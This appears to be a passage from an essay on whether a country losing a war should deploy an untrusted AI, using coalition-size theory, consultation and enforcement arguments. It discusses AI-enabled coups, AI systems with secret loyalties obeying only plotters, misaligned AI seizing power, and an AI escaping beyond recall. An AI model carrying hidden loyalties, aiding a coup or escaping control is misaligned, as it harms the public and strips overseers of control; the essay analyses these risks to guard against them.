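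The theory also explains why supporters may stay loyal to a leader who governs badly. Suppose a leader's coalition has 10 members, drawn from 1,000 people with some say in choosing the leader. A supporter who helps a challenger into power has only about a 1 percent chance of a lasting place in the new coalition, because the challenger can also choose from the other 990.

In the war example, suppose that if the country were defeated, the generals and officials in the coalition would lose their posts and property, and with them half of what their remaining lives are worth. Ordinary citizens would lose a tenth. The coalition's threshold would then be 26 percent and the citizens' 5.1 percent. A leader who needed only the coalition's support could accept a 20 percent risk, even though the citizens would lose an expected 7.4 million life-equivalents.

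The theory gives less reason to expect such leaders to ignore extinction itself, because their supporters would die too. If the public good in the $1,000 example were worth $200 to each person, even a coalition of 10 would choose it over taking $100 each. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2008) disputes the evidence for the theory, arguing that the apparent effect of coalition size comes from a biased statistical method and from the correlation between coalition size and democracy.

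AI could make winning coalitions smaller. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power because it would need fewer people to cooperate. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government, but an elite commando unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. AI systems that obeyed only the plotters would not have refused. Davidson and colleagues want developers to check AI systems for secret loyalties and train them not to help with coups.

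The losing cabinet needs engineers and officers to connect its AI, so they can still refuse. Their refusal may matter much less once the AI is planning the campaign and running the networks. Any requirement for consent therefore has to apply before they connect the AI.

A commenter on Davidson and colleagues' post argues that a human coup of this kind would also make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. The same danger would arise in the war if ministers replaced doubtful officers with the AI, since those officers might have been the first to notice it misbehaving.

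### Consultation in wartime

The cabinet has time to consult outsiders, even during a war. A country can't consult anyone before shooting down a missile, but the cabinet has about ten weeks before its front collapses. The House of Commons voted on Syria in 2013 eight days after the chemical attack that prompted the debate.

Suppose a week's delay raises the chance of defeat with the AI's help from 10 to 12 percent. The country then loses about 100,000 life-equivalents, and the world loses about 60,000 because the rival's gain offsets part of the country's loss. Accepting an AI with a 1 percent risk loses the world 78 million, so a judge who counted everyone would want the delay if it had even a 1 in 1,300 chance of stopping the AI. The country would weigh the delay differently because it bears the loss from waiting.

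Secrecy is a more serious difficulty. A public debate might lead the neighbour to bomb the data centre or enlist an AI of its own. Small groups can decide in secret, as they did in Britain and the United States about the atomic bomb, but they may have little power or information. American presidents can limit notice of their most sensitive covert operations to eight congressional leaders, who cannot block the operations. A secret committee for untrusted AI would need a binding vote and direct access to the evaluators, so that it need not rely on the cabinet's account of the danger. German law lets the government act first in an emergency and ask parliament afterwards. That exception would not work here, because a later vote could not recall an AI that had escaped.

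Voters may also care as little about foreigners as their leaders do. In a survey experiment that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, Americans read about an imaginary war that Iran had started. About 60 percent approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million Iranian civilians to avoid the deaths of 20,000 American soldiers. Approving implies giving each Iranian's life at most 1 percent of the weight of an American soldier's. Refusing the AI in the running example requires a weight of 2.5 percent.

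People probably value bystanders more than enemies, though, and most outsiders are bystanders. Even if the enemy has 120 million people and voters give them no weight, a weight of about 2.6 percent for everyone else is enough for refusal.

Even selfish voters might support a ban if they decided before they knew which country would need the AI. Suppose the world had 160 countries with 50 million people each, all equally likely to be the one losing a war. A rule that let the loser accept a 1 percent risk would give each country a 1 in 160 chance of gaining 2.0 million life-equivalents, and otherwise an average loss of about 0.5 million. Each would expect to lose about 490,000, so each should vote for a ban. A country would prefer to allow the AI only if it thought it had more than a 20 percent chance of being the loser.

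The country that ended up losing would want to break the agreement, so the others would need a physical way to enforce it. From 1959 to 1963 Britain hosted American Thor missiles that neither country could launch alone, because a British officer and an American officer each had to turn a key. An ally could keep similar control over an AI by running it only in its own data centres, as long as the country at war had no copy.
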